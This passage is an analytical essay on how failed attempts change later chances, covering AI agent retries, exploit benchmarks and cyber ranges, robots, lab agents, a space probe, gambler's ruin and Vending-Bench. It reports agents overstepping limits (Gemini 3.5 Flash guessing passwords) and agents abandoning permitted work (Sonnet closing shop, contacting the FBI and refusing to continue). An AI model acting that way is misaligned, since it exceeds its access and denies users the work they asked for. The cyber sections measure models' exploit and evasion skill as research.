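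In one of their experiments, software around the model Qwen3-Coder-30B automatically retried up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. It only repeated harmless queries or checked that the sandbox was responding, and never repeated an edit. It retried in 15 runs after a failed call to Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and in 102 runs with the brief sandbox fault, and all 117 recovered. It also retried in 101 runs where the sandbox had disappeared for good after the agent changed some code, and none of those runs regained the sandbox.

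The contrast comes partly from the design, because the temporary faults lasted only one or two calls. Three tries might not be enough for a real fault of unknown length. The automatic retries also didn't improve recovery from the brief sandbox fault, since the agent had recovered in all 102 comparable runs without them. In 43 of the 102 runs where the agent lost the sandbox late, the changes it had already saved were still good enough to pass the tests.

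Agents often carried on long after the evidence was clear. In the main experiment, which covered eight models and 19,371 runs, agents facing a permanent barrier took an average of 7.5 steps to see enough to recognise it, then made about 39 more calls. 34% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. Adding a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 7%.

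The same tool caused a few agents to give up too early. In ten runs with the brief sandbox fault, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5, the agent asked for help and stopped before writing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two calls. All ten runs failed. The same two models kept working in 14 runs where they met the fault in a similar way, and eight of those passed. The groups are small and Chen and colleagues did not assign agents to them at random, but continuing was still worthwhile.

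Persistence can also cause new problems. When Gemini 3.5 Flash faced a permanent barrier and had no tool for requesting help, it tried to guess passwords in 16% of runs. On a system that limits wrong tries, those guesses could lock an account unrelated to the original fault.

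## Services that crash after a failed exploit

An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a flaw in software to do something the software should prevent, such as reading a protected file or running an intruder's code. Criminals use exploits to break in, and security testers use them with the owner's permission to find out which flaws matter. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 exploit-writing tasks. In each task, an agent starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and has to develop that input into a working exploit.

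### Why a failed exploit can crash a program

Many serious flaws let an outsider overwrite part of a program's memory. A successful exploit changes the memory in a controlled way, but one that is slightly wrong damages the program's data and often crashes it. Other kinds of flaws carry less risk of a crash. For example, if a website lets visitors insert their own commands into its database queries, a failed command normally leaves the site running.

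Some defences make crashes more likely. Modern systems place a program's code and data at random addresses in memory, and an exploit that relies on the wrong address usually crashes the program. Another defence puts a secret value next to sensitive data, and the program stops if that value has changed. Both can turn a break-in into a brief outage, which is nearly always better for the owner and may also alert them to the attack.

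### How Metasploit classifies exploits

Before running an exploit on a working system, security testers need to know whether it might crash the system. Metasploit, a widely used public collection of exploits, gives each one a rank. The top rank, "Excellent", is for exploits that never crash the service. "Average" exploits are generally unreliable but work at least half the time on common systems, and "Low" ones work less than half the time. The bottom rank, "Manual", includes exploits that succeed 15% of the time or less and do little more than make the service unavailable. Rapid7 (2012), the company behind Metasploit, presented the ranks as a guide to safe testing, with five stars for exploits that cannot destabilise the target.

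A single rank combines the chance of success with the damage a failure does, so new exploits in the collection must also carry separate labels. Metasploit's *definition of module reliability side effects and stability* describes these labels. The right-hand column below shows what some of them imply for a second try.

| Metasploit's description | Likely odds on the next try |
|---|---|
| Should not crash the service or operating system | About the same |
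| May crash the service, but it will restart | Possibly the same, after a short gap |
| May crash the service, which stays down | Zero until someone restarts it |
| May fail on the first attempt | Possibly higher |
| Not expected to work reliably (it may work only once) | Possibly lower |
| Leaves a sign of the attack in the logs | Lower if someone acts on it |
| May lock an account | Zero for any step that needs the account |

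The labels don't include probabilities, so they can't give a value for h_2, the chance that a second try succeeds after a first failure. But they do show that people who use exploits professionally don't expect every try to have the same odds. The fourth row shows that the odds can also improve.

### After the crash

Many services restart automatically after a crash. Suppose a program can arrange its memory in 256 equally likely ways, and an exploit works only if the attacker guesses the right one. As with guesses at a login code, the odds for each try stay at 1 in 256 if the program picks a new arrangement at every restart, and rise slightly with each failure if it keeps the old one. The chance of success within 100 tries is 32% if the arrangement changes and 39% if it stays the same.

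If the program stays down after five crashes, the chance is about 2% in both cases. In this example, limiting restarts protects the program much more than changing the arrangement does. Some systems temporarily block a program from restarting after too many crashes, which works like a timed lockout. Modern systems have far more than 256 possible arrangements, so blind guessing is much less likely to succeed than in this example.

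If nothing restarts the service automatically, further attempts cannot succeed until a person restarts it. The crash counts as a failure only if the attacker was trying to get in, since it achieves the goal of an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service.

A log entry lowers the odds of a later success only if someone reads it, finds the cause and blocks the attacker or repairs the flaw. A *patch*, a software update that removes the flaw, has the most lasting effect because it stops that exploit on every system that installs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, watch continuously for suspicious activity and be ready to isolate compromised systems. An organisation that follows this advice gives an attacker little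 time for a second try.

### Resets and defenders in cyber benchmarks

In ExploitGym, the agent attacks a remote program and can ask a control server to return it to a clean state during an attempt. For flaws in Linux, every new connection gets its own virtual machine. A two-hour attempt can therefore include many failed exploits, none of which has a lasting effect on the target.

Reporting pass@1 instead of pass@k removes the benefit of resets between attempts but not of resets within an attempt, so the problem is harder to fix than the earlier sections suggested. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Mythos Preview averaged 226 model calls per successful attempt. Most calls probably didn't launch an exploit, but an agent that crashed the target dozens of times could still score a success without penalty. Switching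 the defences on lowered success rates substantially, though not to zero. These defences are built into the software, and none of them locks out an attacker after a failed exploit.

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) also requires "deterministic reset" for each of its 20 small targets, so that agents with and without access to the source code face the same task.

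The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that an agent has to take over step by step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which would take people an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Neither range had active defenders, and setting off an alert had no consequences for the model.

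AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger protection. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The choice between pass@1 and pass@k makes no difference for a model that always succeeds, so what matters is how the range responds to the model's actions during a run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to incidents. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

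The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A security team that noticed a failed step in the first hour would have had most of a day to react. We don't know whether a team would have noticed, and the NCSC says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

A model can get better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden. The AI security lab Irregular tested both skills in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. These tests measure individual skills, so they don't show how often a full attack would be caught, but they suggest that the newer model's failures would be about as visible as the older one's.

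Irregular's benchmark, FrontierCyber, uses real phones, databases and online services with their defences in place. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that each evaluation uses a fixed snapshot of the systems, because updates would change the difficulty from week to week. This keeps scores comparable, but it also means the systems can't be patched in response to a failed attack.

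Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of *capture-the-flag* tasks, hacking puzzles in which a player has to find a hidden piece of text. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone leave out the help AI may give to defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) addresses this by running AI attackers on the same networks with and without AI defenders, a comparison that can measure how much the defenders reduce the attackers' success. It would measure h_2 as well only if the defenders kept what they had learned, and any changes they had made, when the attacker came back.

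### Some attempts succeed and others fail

In January 2026, AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries published a joint exercise on how to test agents. For the cybersecurity part, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026) ran two openly released models ten times on each of the 79 capture-the-flag tasks in the Intercode benchmark. One model solved 45 tasks (57%) in some attempts but not others, and the second model had such mixed results on 39 (49%). The researchers suggested that pass@10 may be a better measure than average success where one success is enough, and that future exercises could consider pass@k.

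In many puzzles, a failed attempt does not change the odds of the next one. One Intercode task, for example, gives the agent an encrypted message and the files needed to decrypt it. A wrong answer leaves those files unchanged, so a second attempt has the same chance of success even without a reset.

Some of the variation came from the test setup rather than the models. In the encryption task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt gave the wrong name for one of the files. A keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Pass@k is less sensitive to such faults than the average is, which is another reason to use it for measuring ability.

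On a live target, though, one success is enough only if the attacker still has access by the time an attempt would succeed. Three successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones give a pass@5 of 92%, using the formula from the first section. Suppose the true success rate on a similar real network is 30%, and that each failed attempt may lead the defenders to shut the attacker out for good.

| Chance that a failure ends the attacker's access | Overall chance of success within ten attempts |
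|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

These shut-out rates are invented, and real ones can't be measured on a range without defenders. A test with resets measures the case in the first row. Even a fairly inattentive security team that shuts the attacker out after one failed attempt in ten would noticeably lower the attacker's chance of success, and a team that does so after half of them would cut that chance by more than half.

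The gap is smaller when failures are hard to notice. In the joint exercise, one of the models gave up in about 40% of its failed runs under the standard prompt. An agent that stops after reading some files may leave no trace worth investigating, but one that crashes the login server probably will.

### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker who can obtain the same software can test exploits in private and use only one that has already worked. Pass@k is then a fair measure of the private stage. The overall chance of success is the chance of finding a working exploit in private multiplied by the chance that it also works on the live target. If these are 92% and 50%, and a failure on the live target ends the attack, the overall chance is 46%.

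Some benchmarks let agents practice an exploit before using it on the real target. ExploitGym supplies the compiled program and the script that launches it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) has one container where the agent can run the vulnerable program and a separate "victim" that holds the secret. A tester could in principle use this separation to ignore failures on the copy and count every failure on the victim. ExploitGym separates practice from the real attempt less clearly, because its agents can also reset the real target.

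Rehearsing an exploit on a copy of the target helps more when the copy matches closely. *ExploitBench* (2026) points out that an exploit that works today may not work tomorrow, because the software a program relies on changes. A close copy is easy to get for a web browser or an open-source program, but much harder to get for a company's internal network or an online service that runs only on its owner's machines. AISI tested AI models on a staging environment with exactly the same detection systems and defences as its live system, but AISI owned both.

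Rehearsing on a perfect copy of the target doesn't remove chance. An exploit that works half the time in rehearsal because memory addresses are random will work only half the time on the live target. An attacker also can't easily rehearse how the security staff will react.

### Other targets and other ways in

An attacker may also move on to another organisation after a failure. For someone willing to steal from any company, a new target offers another first attempt, just as a reset would, and the overall chance of success can grow quickly with the number of targets. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it "perhaps likely" that today's best models, working without human help, can already break into a portion of the country's company networks. Measuring this threat requires the share of different networks that fall to a first attack. Ten attempts at one simulated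 network can't provide that share, since some real networks are better protected than others.

The reply also assumes that the other targets don't learn of a failure at one of them. If a crash report leads the software's maker to the flaw, the maker can patch it for every customer that installs the update. When all the targets run the same software in the same way, an exploit may work on all of them or on none, in which case extra targets add little to the chance of success.

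An attacker may need to get into only one of an organisation's hundreds of machines. Having so many targets helps the attacker if failed attempts go unnoticed, or if different teams look after the machines and don't talk to each other. If one competent team watches all the machines, a crash on the first can lead them to patch the rest.

None of this helps an attacker who needs the secrets of one particular company, has no good copy of its systems and faces a team that reacts to failed attempts. The closest available score for that case is pass@1 on a test that also forbids resets during the attempt. Pass@k with free resets is still a good measure of whether a model can find a working exploit at all.

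## Used-up materials, damaged equipment and missed time windows

A crashed server usually works again after a restart, and an attacker who has the same software can practise on a copy. Failures in physical tasks are harder to undo. A robot that knocks over a can has to continue with the can on its side, and a chemist who mixes the wrong liquids can't separate them. Some physical failures make the next attempt harder or impossible. Others leave success possible but lower the best result still achievable.

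### Robots that try again without a reset

*FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms that retry tasks in the same scene after failing. After each failure the arm returned to its starting position, but every object stayed where the failed attempt had left it. The experiments used nine simulated tasks, such as opening a door and stacking blocks, and three on a real arm: closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and pouring from a teapot.

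The arm followed a *policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and the arm's own position into movements. The policy had learned by imitating successful demonstrations, between 3 and 100 for each simulated task. Demonstrations rarely include the scenes that failures leave behind. In one task, the gripper pushed a can away while trying to grasp it, so the next attempt began with the can in an unfamiliar place.

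The table shows four of the simulated tasks. The last column is calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^5, where p is the success rate for one attempt.

| Task | One attempt | Up to five attempts, same policy | Up to five attempts with FAR | Five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 47% | 81% | 87% | 96% |
| Stack two blocks | 43% | 61% | 69% | 94% |
| Pull a cube to a target | 59% | 64% | 71% | 99% |
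| Poke a cube to a target with a tool | 36% | 37% | 39% | 89% |

On the poking task, four extra attempts with the same policy raised the success rate by about one percentage point. Retries helped much more on the door task, although that result varied widely between repeats of the experiment.

Displaced objects probably explain only part of the shortfall. A policy also tends to repeat its mistakes, even when the scene has hardly changed. Some starting positions are also harder than others, which makes the last column too optimistic. To separate these causes, Hao and colleagues would have needed to compare second attempts in the disturbed scene with second attempts from the same starting position after a full reset.

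Failure-Aware Retry (FAR) is a method for making the robot's next attempt different. A second network estimates how close the robot is to success at each moment. After a failure, the software finds the short sequences of movement after which that estimate fell most, and treats the worst 10% as the likely mistakes. For each one, it draws 64 alternatives from the policy, discards those too similar to the mistake or too far from it, and keeps the eight that the second network rates highest. It then adjusts the policy to prefer them, which takes up to about three seconds. During the retry, it also adds small random nudges to the arm's movements.

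On six of the simulated tasks, the average success rate was 47% with one attempt, 59% with ordinary retries and 63% with FAR. On the other three it was 52%, 65% and 71%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra attempts themselves. An older method, which steers the robot away from movements that failed before, did about as well as ordinary retries. Hao and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a failed attempt changes the scene. Once the gripper has pushed the can aside, what the robot learned from the failure is partly out of date, and avoiding the old movement does little to help it reach the can's new position.

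On the real arm, with up to three attempts per episode, FAR's average success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher than that of a single attempt. That is seven more successes in 60 episodes, so a few lucky episodes could have changed the figure noticeably.

### What a reset is worth

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of resets more directly by testing general-purpose coding agents on simulated robots. The agent normally sees only what the robot's sensors detect and can't reset the scene. GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of 391 difficult tasks under these conditions. It solved 53% when it had unlimited resets and could save a scene and return to it. Giving it the exact state of every object instead raised the rate to 45%, and giving it both kinds of help raised it to 68%.

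Besides undoing damage, resets let the agent practise a hard step without repeating the easier ones before it. In 66% of the successes with resets, the agent started the successful run from a saved scene. Some failures would have disappeared on a second run anyway. Of 91 failures at steps that need precision, a rerun with neither kind of help solved 19%, while a rerun with resets solved 36%. The difference, about 16 failures, is a better estimate of what resets contribute at such steps than the full 36%.

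Without a reset, some failures end the task. In one test, a robot has to put three batteries into a bin. The three strongest agents each got the first battery in, then tipped the robot over on the way to the second. This left the robot in a *dead end*, a state from which no later attempt can succeed.

A real robot can't reload a saved scene, so someone has to put the objects back. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote software that lets two-armed robots put the objects back themselves. For delicate jobs, the robot returns to the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before a pin goes into its hole. If the robot moves outside set safety limits, the attempt counts as a failure and a reset starts immediately, which protects the equipment.

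Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that resetting only to convenient scenes keeps the trials running but removes the situations in which a robot's program most needs testing. For example, a robot that always restarts just above the hole gets no practice at picking up a pin it has dropped on the floor.

Xiao and colleagues also use an unusual score, which counts a task as completed if the robot succeeds within a fixed number of retries (eight in their tests), each following a failure the robot has seen. They distinguish this from the best of several independent attempts because it includes the ability to recover. The robots reached 99% on tasks such as cutting a zip tie. Eight independent tries would also give 99% if each succeeded only 44% of the time, so the score doesn't show how often the first try works. In simulation, all three coding agents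 solved a block-pushing task, but two of them failed at it on real robots, where friction and the movement of objects vary from trial to trial.

### Losing a try and losing the sample

A failed laboratory experiment always uses up a try, and sometimes it also destroys an irreplaceable sample. Ruining a film on a cheap glass plate wastes one run, but if a machine spoils a patient's only biopsy, more runs won't help.

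*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which each failure used up only one of a limited number of tries. An agent based on GPT-5.5 could run 18 experiments in a real automated laboratory that grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agent chose the temperature of the surface on which each film grew, from 56 options between 200 and 750 °C in steps of ten. The goal was a well-ordered crystal, with order measured by the ratio of two X-ray peaks. The agent had to predict the result before each experiment, and it alternated between temperatures it expected to work and temperatures it expected to fail.

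The agent expected 600 °C to be near the best temperature, but the first film had a ratio of 0.001. It wrongly concluded that the best temperature must be lower. It then tried 700 °C, expecting a failure, and got a ratio of 35.6. For its tenth film, at 650 °C, it predicted 0.2 and got 54.9. The best film of the series, at 670 °C, reached 61.6. All films grown at 630 °C or below failed, with ratios under 0.1.

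Each film grew on a fresh surface, so a failure did not harm the next one. The agent's chances improved during the series because it was learning which conditions to try. They could not have improved if the attempts had been independent, because the agent would have started each one with the same mistaken belief about 600 °C.

How much the agent learned from a failure depended on what it already knew. The first failure didn't show whether the right temperature was higher or lower, and the agent guessed wrong. Later failures at 620 and 630 °C were much more informative because, together with the success at 650 °C, they narrowed the threshold to a 20-degree range. The agent learned most from the two films that succeeded when it had expected them to fail. But this was an easy search, with one variable and one film per temperature, and a conventional optimisation program had already found the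 best condition on the same equipment. The small differences among the best films may be due to chance.

Other laboratories have reported useful results from similarly few experiments. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent set up and supervised an optimisation program for flow chemistry, in which chemicals react while moving through a tube. The yield rose from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. Another series aimed for drops of liquid to meet a surface at an angle within one degree of 65°. Partway through, the agent noticed and corrected a measurement fault. The final angle was 67.8°, just outside the target range. An undetected fault of this kind can waste more than one run, because the false readings also influence the choice of later experiments.

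The number of measurements an agent is allowed can change how it searches. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 5 chose which samples on a plate to measure, with a limit on the number of injections into the instrument. It typically measured the best sample around its seventh injection. When it had 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the samples in order and reached the best one on its 21st. The 28-injection result comes from a single run, so it's weak evidence, but a test with a high limit may not show how an agent behaves when material is short.

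*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) includes materials that an agent can't recover after using them. Its 52 tasks are built from the records of real laboratories. The agent describes an experiment in words, and a second AI agent replies with the recorded result or an estimate calculated from the laboratory's data. The second agent also tracks which samples are used up. For most tasks, the budget is one to three times what an expert's solution requires. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 45 out of 100.

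Running out of material rarely caused failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 runs on tasks that needed experiments, but only one of those runs failed because it had used up a scarce material before testing. In seven, it accepted an explanation without checking it. For example, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the smallest transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the sample. Of 21 failed runs analyzed, only eight had spent at least 90% of the budget, and doubling the budget turned just two failures into passes. But these budgets left some room for error, and a laboratory with enough material for only one or two tries would have much less.

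Whether to use scarce material on a preliminary test depends on how much there is. Suppose a laboratory has enough of a rare sample for four tries, each with a 30% chance of success. Using all four gives an overall chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If the laboratory uses one portion on a test that raises the chance of each remaining try to 50%, the overall chance is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. With enough for only two tries, the test would lower the overall chance from 51% to 50%, because it would leave only one try.

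*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command in an automated laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) describes agents that waste trials on experiments the machines can't carry out, such as those using mixtures that clog the dispenser or turn to gel too early. A clog may also spoil the next experiment, even a well-designed one. The review adds that instruments drift and chemicals age, so the odds of success can fall between attempts even when no attempt caused damage.

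### A year of crops

Time is the scarcest resource in some experiments. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), an agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. It sets the temperature, carbon dioxide, lighting and ventilation for each crop and can't change them after planting. A crop takes 180 days, and the agent learns the crop's profit only at the end. Stopping early destroys the crop. After the year, the agent recommends one combination of settings, which a private evaluator tests using weather from three other years.

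The schedule leaves almost no slack. Cleaning takes two days, and the last permitted planting date is day 183. A crop planted on day 0 therefore leaves its compartment ready on day 182, one day before the deadline, and the year has room for at most eight full crops. If the first planting is two days late, that compartment can't grow a second crop unless the agent destroys the first. A poor choice of settings wastes half a year in one compartment.

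Ding and Feng tested three low-cost language models on 48 simulated sites. A grower's standard settings, used without any experiments, earned an average of €29.34 per square metre. After a year of experiments, the models' recommendations earned between €28.02 and €29.62, while a conventional optimisation program reached €33.62. The models improved on their initial guesses by €1.27 to €2.65, but only the largest gain was statistically clear.

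The comparison favours the optimisation program, which began with the grower's settings and had been tuned on other sites, while the models had neither advantage. When the simulation used a higher rate of heat exchange through the side walls, the gap shrank for all three models, and one of them matched the optimisation program.

In at least 94% of the campaigns in which the models could read measurements from growing crops, they waited for the whole first batch to finish before planting anything new. They could have planted empty compartments mid-season, using the measurements so far. The optimisation program did stagger its planting this way, but access to the measurements didn't improve its results either. The models' weaker results were therefore probably due more to where they started and which settings they tried than to waiting.

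A mistake in SlowLab affects only the current campaign. The next one starts again on day 0 with four empty compartments, whereas a real research station would have lost the year.

### Akatsuki's second attempt

JAXA, Japan's space agency, lost much more time to one failure. Its probe Akatsuki reached Venus on 6 December 2010 and had to fire its main engine for about 12 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. The engine stopped after less than three minutes, and the probe flew past. Such a burn works only close to the planet, and by the time the engineers had worked out what had happened, Venus was too far behind for another try.

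The failure had also damaged the engine. Salt deposits had blocked a valve in the fuel system, so the engine burned too little fuel for the amount of oxidiser and overheated. In test firings in September 2011, it produced only about a tenth of the expected thrust. JAXA decided to rely on four small thrusters designed for turning the probe. These need no oxidiser, so the engineers released the remaining 65 kg to lighten the probe.

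They then had to wait for Venus. The probe was circling the Sun every 203 days and Venus takes 225, so the time between meetings would have been

203 × 225 / (225 − 203) ≈ 2,076 days

or 5.7 years. Thruster burns in November 2011 changed the probe's path and shortened the wait. On 7 December 2015, the four thrusters fired for about 20 minutes and put Akatsuki into orbit.

| | Plan for 2010 | Result from 2015 |
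|---|---|---|
| Engine | Main engine, about 12 minutes | Four small thrusters, about 20 minutes |
| Time for one orbit | About 30 hours | About 11 days, after later adjustments |
| Greatest distance from Venus | About 80,000 km | About 370,000 km |

At the far end of its orbit, the probe was more than four times as far from Venus as planned, so its cameras could capture less detail there. The wait for a second attempt had also taken it past its design life of four and a half years. It still observed the planet's atmosphere for more than eight years, until JAXA lost contact in April 2024.

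The first failure reduced both the likelihood and the value of a later success. A score that recorded only whether the probe entered orbit would leave out the lost value and show a failure followed by a full success. The formula for success within k attempts also leaves it out, because it treats every success as equally valuable. The second attempt was possible only because the probe had other thrusters and enough fuel for them. Without those, h_2 would have been zero.

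### Benchmarks with a running clock

AI agents that control machines face much shorter time windows. Most tests pause the simulated world while the model thinks, but *Embodied First Exam* also has a Realtime version in which the world keeps moving, which penalises slow decisions. For example, a thrown ball may land before the agent has decided where to hold the cup. Wang and colleagues ran 54 tasks with and without the pause, keeping the starting scene and the rule for success the same.

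| Agent | Tasks solved when the world pauses | Tasks solved when it keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

All three agents did worse against the clock, though the exact differences are uncertain because each agent had only one attempt at each test. The share of tests that none of the study's eight agents solved was 63% in Realtime and 50% when the world paused. The clock probably also changed how agents worked. In 61% of a sample of attempts in which the world paused, they controlled the robot directly, one short series of movements at a time, while in 97% of the Realtime attempts they used a program, which can react without waiting for the model to think. The hardest tasks to simulate run slower than real time, some at half speed, so agents have more time to think than they would with a real robot.

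SlowLab also has a calendar, but its days pass only when the agent moves time forward. Growing a crop uses up months, but the agent can take as long as it likes to decide what to plant without using up any days. In the Realtime tests, thinking uses up time too, but each new run starts from the same scene with the full time limit. An agent that missed the ball would get the same throw again, whereas Akatsuki's engineers had to wait five years for another chance.

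## Money lost in failed attempts

Failed attempts can use up a person's money, but the person can usually decide how much to risk on each one. Suppose a trader with $1,000 loses $200 on goods that nobody buys. The trader can keep risking $200 at a time, which leaves four more tries, or cut each purchase to $160, which leaves five but means each success brings in a fifth less. Either way, the loss limits what later tries can achieve, even if the next purchase is as likely to sell as the first. Large losses are also hard to make up, since a trader who loses half the money has to double the rest to recover.

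When nothing is left, the tries stop. Bankruptcy is therefore a dead end unless someone puts in more money.

### Gambler's ruin

Mathematicians call the standard model of this problem *gambler's ruin*. A player starts with i units of money and bets one unit at a time, winning a unit with probability p and losing one with probability q = 1 − p. The game ends when the player reaches a target of N units or has nothing left.

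Let P(i) be the chance of reaching the target from i units. The next bet leaves the player with either i + 1 or i − 1 units, so

P(i) = p × P(i+1) + q × P(i−1)

with P(0) = 0, because ruin is a dead end, and P(N) = 1. Rearranging gives P(i+1) − P(i) = (q/p) × (P(i) − P(i−1)). Each extra unit of money therefore adds q/p times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it. Adding up these steps gives the formula

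P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

If p is exactly one half, all the steps are equal and P(i) is simply i/N.

With a 55% chance of winning each bet, q/p is 0.818. A player who starts with 10 units has a (1 − 0.134)/(1 − 0.018), or 88%, chance of reaching a target of 20. A player who starts with 5 has a 64.5% chance.

The first player may lose five units early on and end up in the second player's position. The next bet still has a 55% chance of winning, so a record of single bets would show no harm from the losses, but the chance of reaching the target has fallen by more than 23 percentage points. Each loss lowers that chance by more as the money runs down. Dropping from ten units to nine lowers it by 3 points, while losing the last unit lowers it by 18.5.

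The size of the bets matters too. The table shows the chance of turning 10 units into 20.

| Size of each bet | If each bet wins 55% of the time | If each bet wins 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 88% | 12% |
| 2 units | 73% | 27% |
| 5 units | 60% | 40% |
| 10 units | 55% | 45% |

When a player makes many small bets, the result depends more on the odds and less on luck. This helps if the odds are good, but a player whose bets usually lose has the best chance of reaching a target amount by staking everything at once.

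The model suits a small trader who must pay for goods before finding out whether they'll sell, and who has no other source of funds. Most businesses have more options. For instance, an owner can add capital. If a backer agrees to provide another 5 units the first time the player with 5 goes broke, the chance of reaching 20 rises from 64.5% to 87%. That is almost as good as starting with 10, and the backer has to pay only about 35% of the time.

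A business is also harder to run than the game because rent is due whether or not anything sells. A one-unit bet at 55% gains 0.1 units on average, so a 0.1-unit fee per bet would cancel the advantage. Suppliers often charge more per item on small orders, which makes cautious stakes less attractive than in the table. The odds also change as the owner learns what customers want, and a slump can make many purchases fail at once.

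### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether AI agents could run a small business for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email, sets prices and has the machine restocked. Demand depends on price, weather, the day of the week and random noise.

A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which includes unsold goods at their wholesale price. Each model had five runs, each starting with $500.

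| Model | Average net worth at the end | Lowest of five runs | Average units sold | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

One person tried the task for five hours and finished with $844. Sonnet's average was far higher, but it made a profit in only three of five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini.

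Most of the bad runs began when the agent assumed, on the morning of the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email, that the goods had already arrived. They often came later in the day, so the attempt to restock failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations and rarely recovered.

In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business. It announced that it was closing, then found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. It refused to continue, although it had $476 left. Haiku accused a supplier of keeping $272.50 for goods that had arrived, and sent daily demands that grew to $30,926.50 while the fees used up its money. In its worst run, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect.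 Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up in one run, but hundreds of messages later it rechecked the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

These runs don't fit gambler's ruin well, because agents such as Sonnet in its shortest run stopped trading long before they ran out of money. Backlund and Petersson write that every model had runs that went bankrupt, but the lowest final net worth they report for any model is $157. Both can be true because an agent can have goods in storage and no cash for the fee.

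A further experiment, with GPT-4o mini, varied the starting balance and the daily fee. Starting with $100 instead of $500 greatly reduced sales, as gambler's ruin would predict, because the agent had less time to place an order before the fees used up its cash. Starting with $2,500 helped only slightly, if at all. At $5 a day, $500 covers 100 days of fees without any sales, and no run lasted that long. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

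### The current version and its scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer test, which lasts a simulated year. The agent still starts with $500 and owes a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt about a week and a half later. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Only the final bank balance counts towards the score, so unsold goods add nothing.

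The table gives average scores from autumn 2026. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news item of 15 November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Most of the others come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |
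| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
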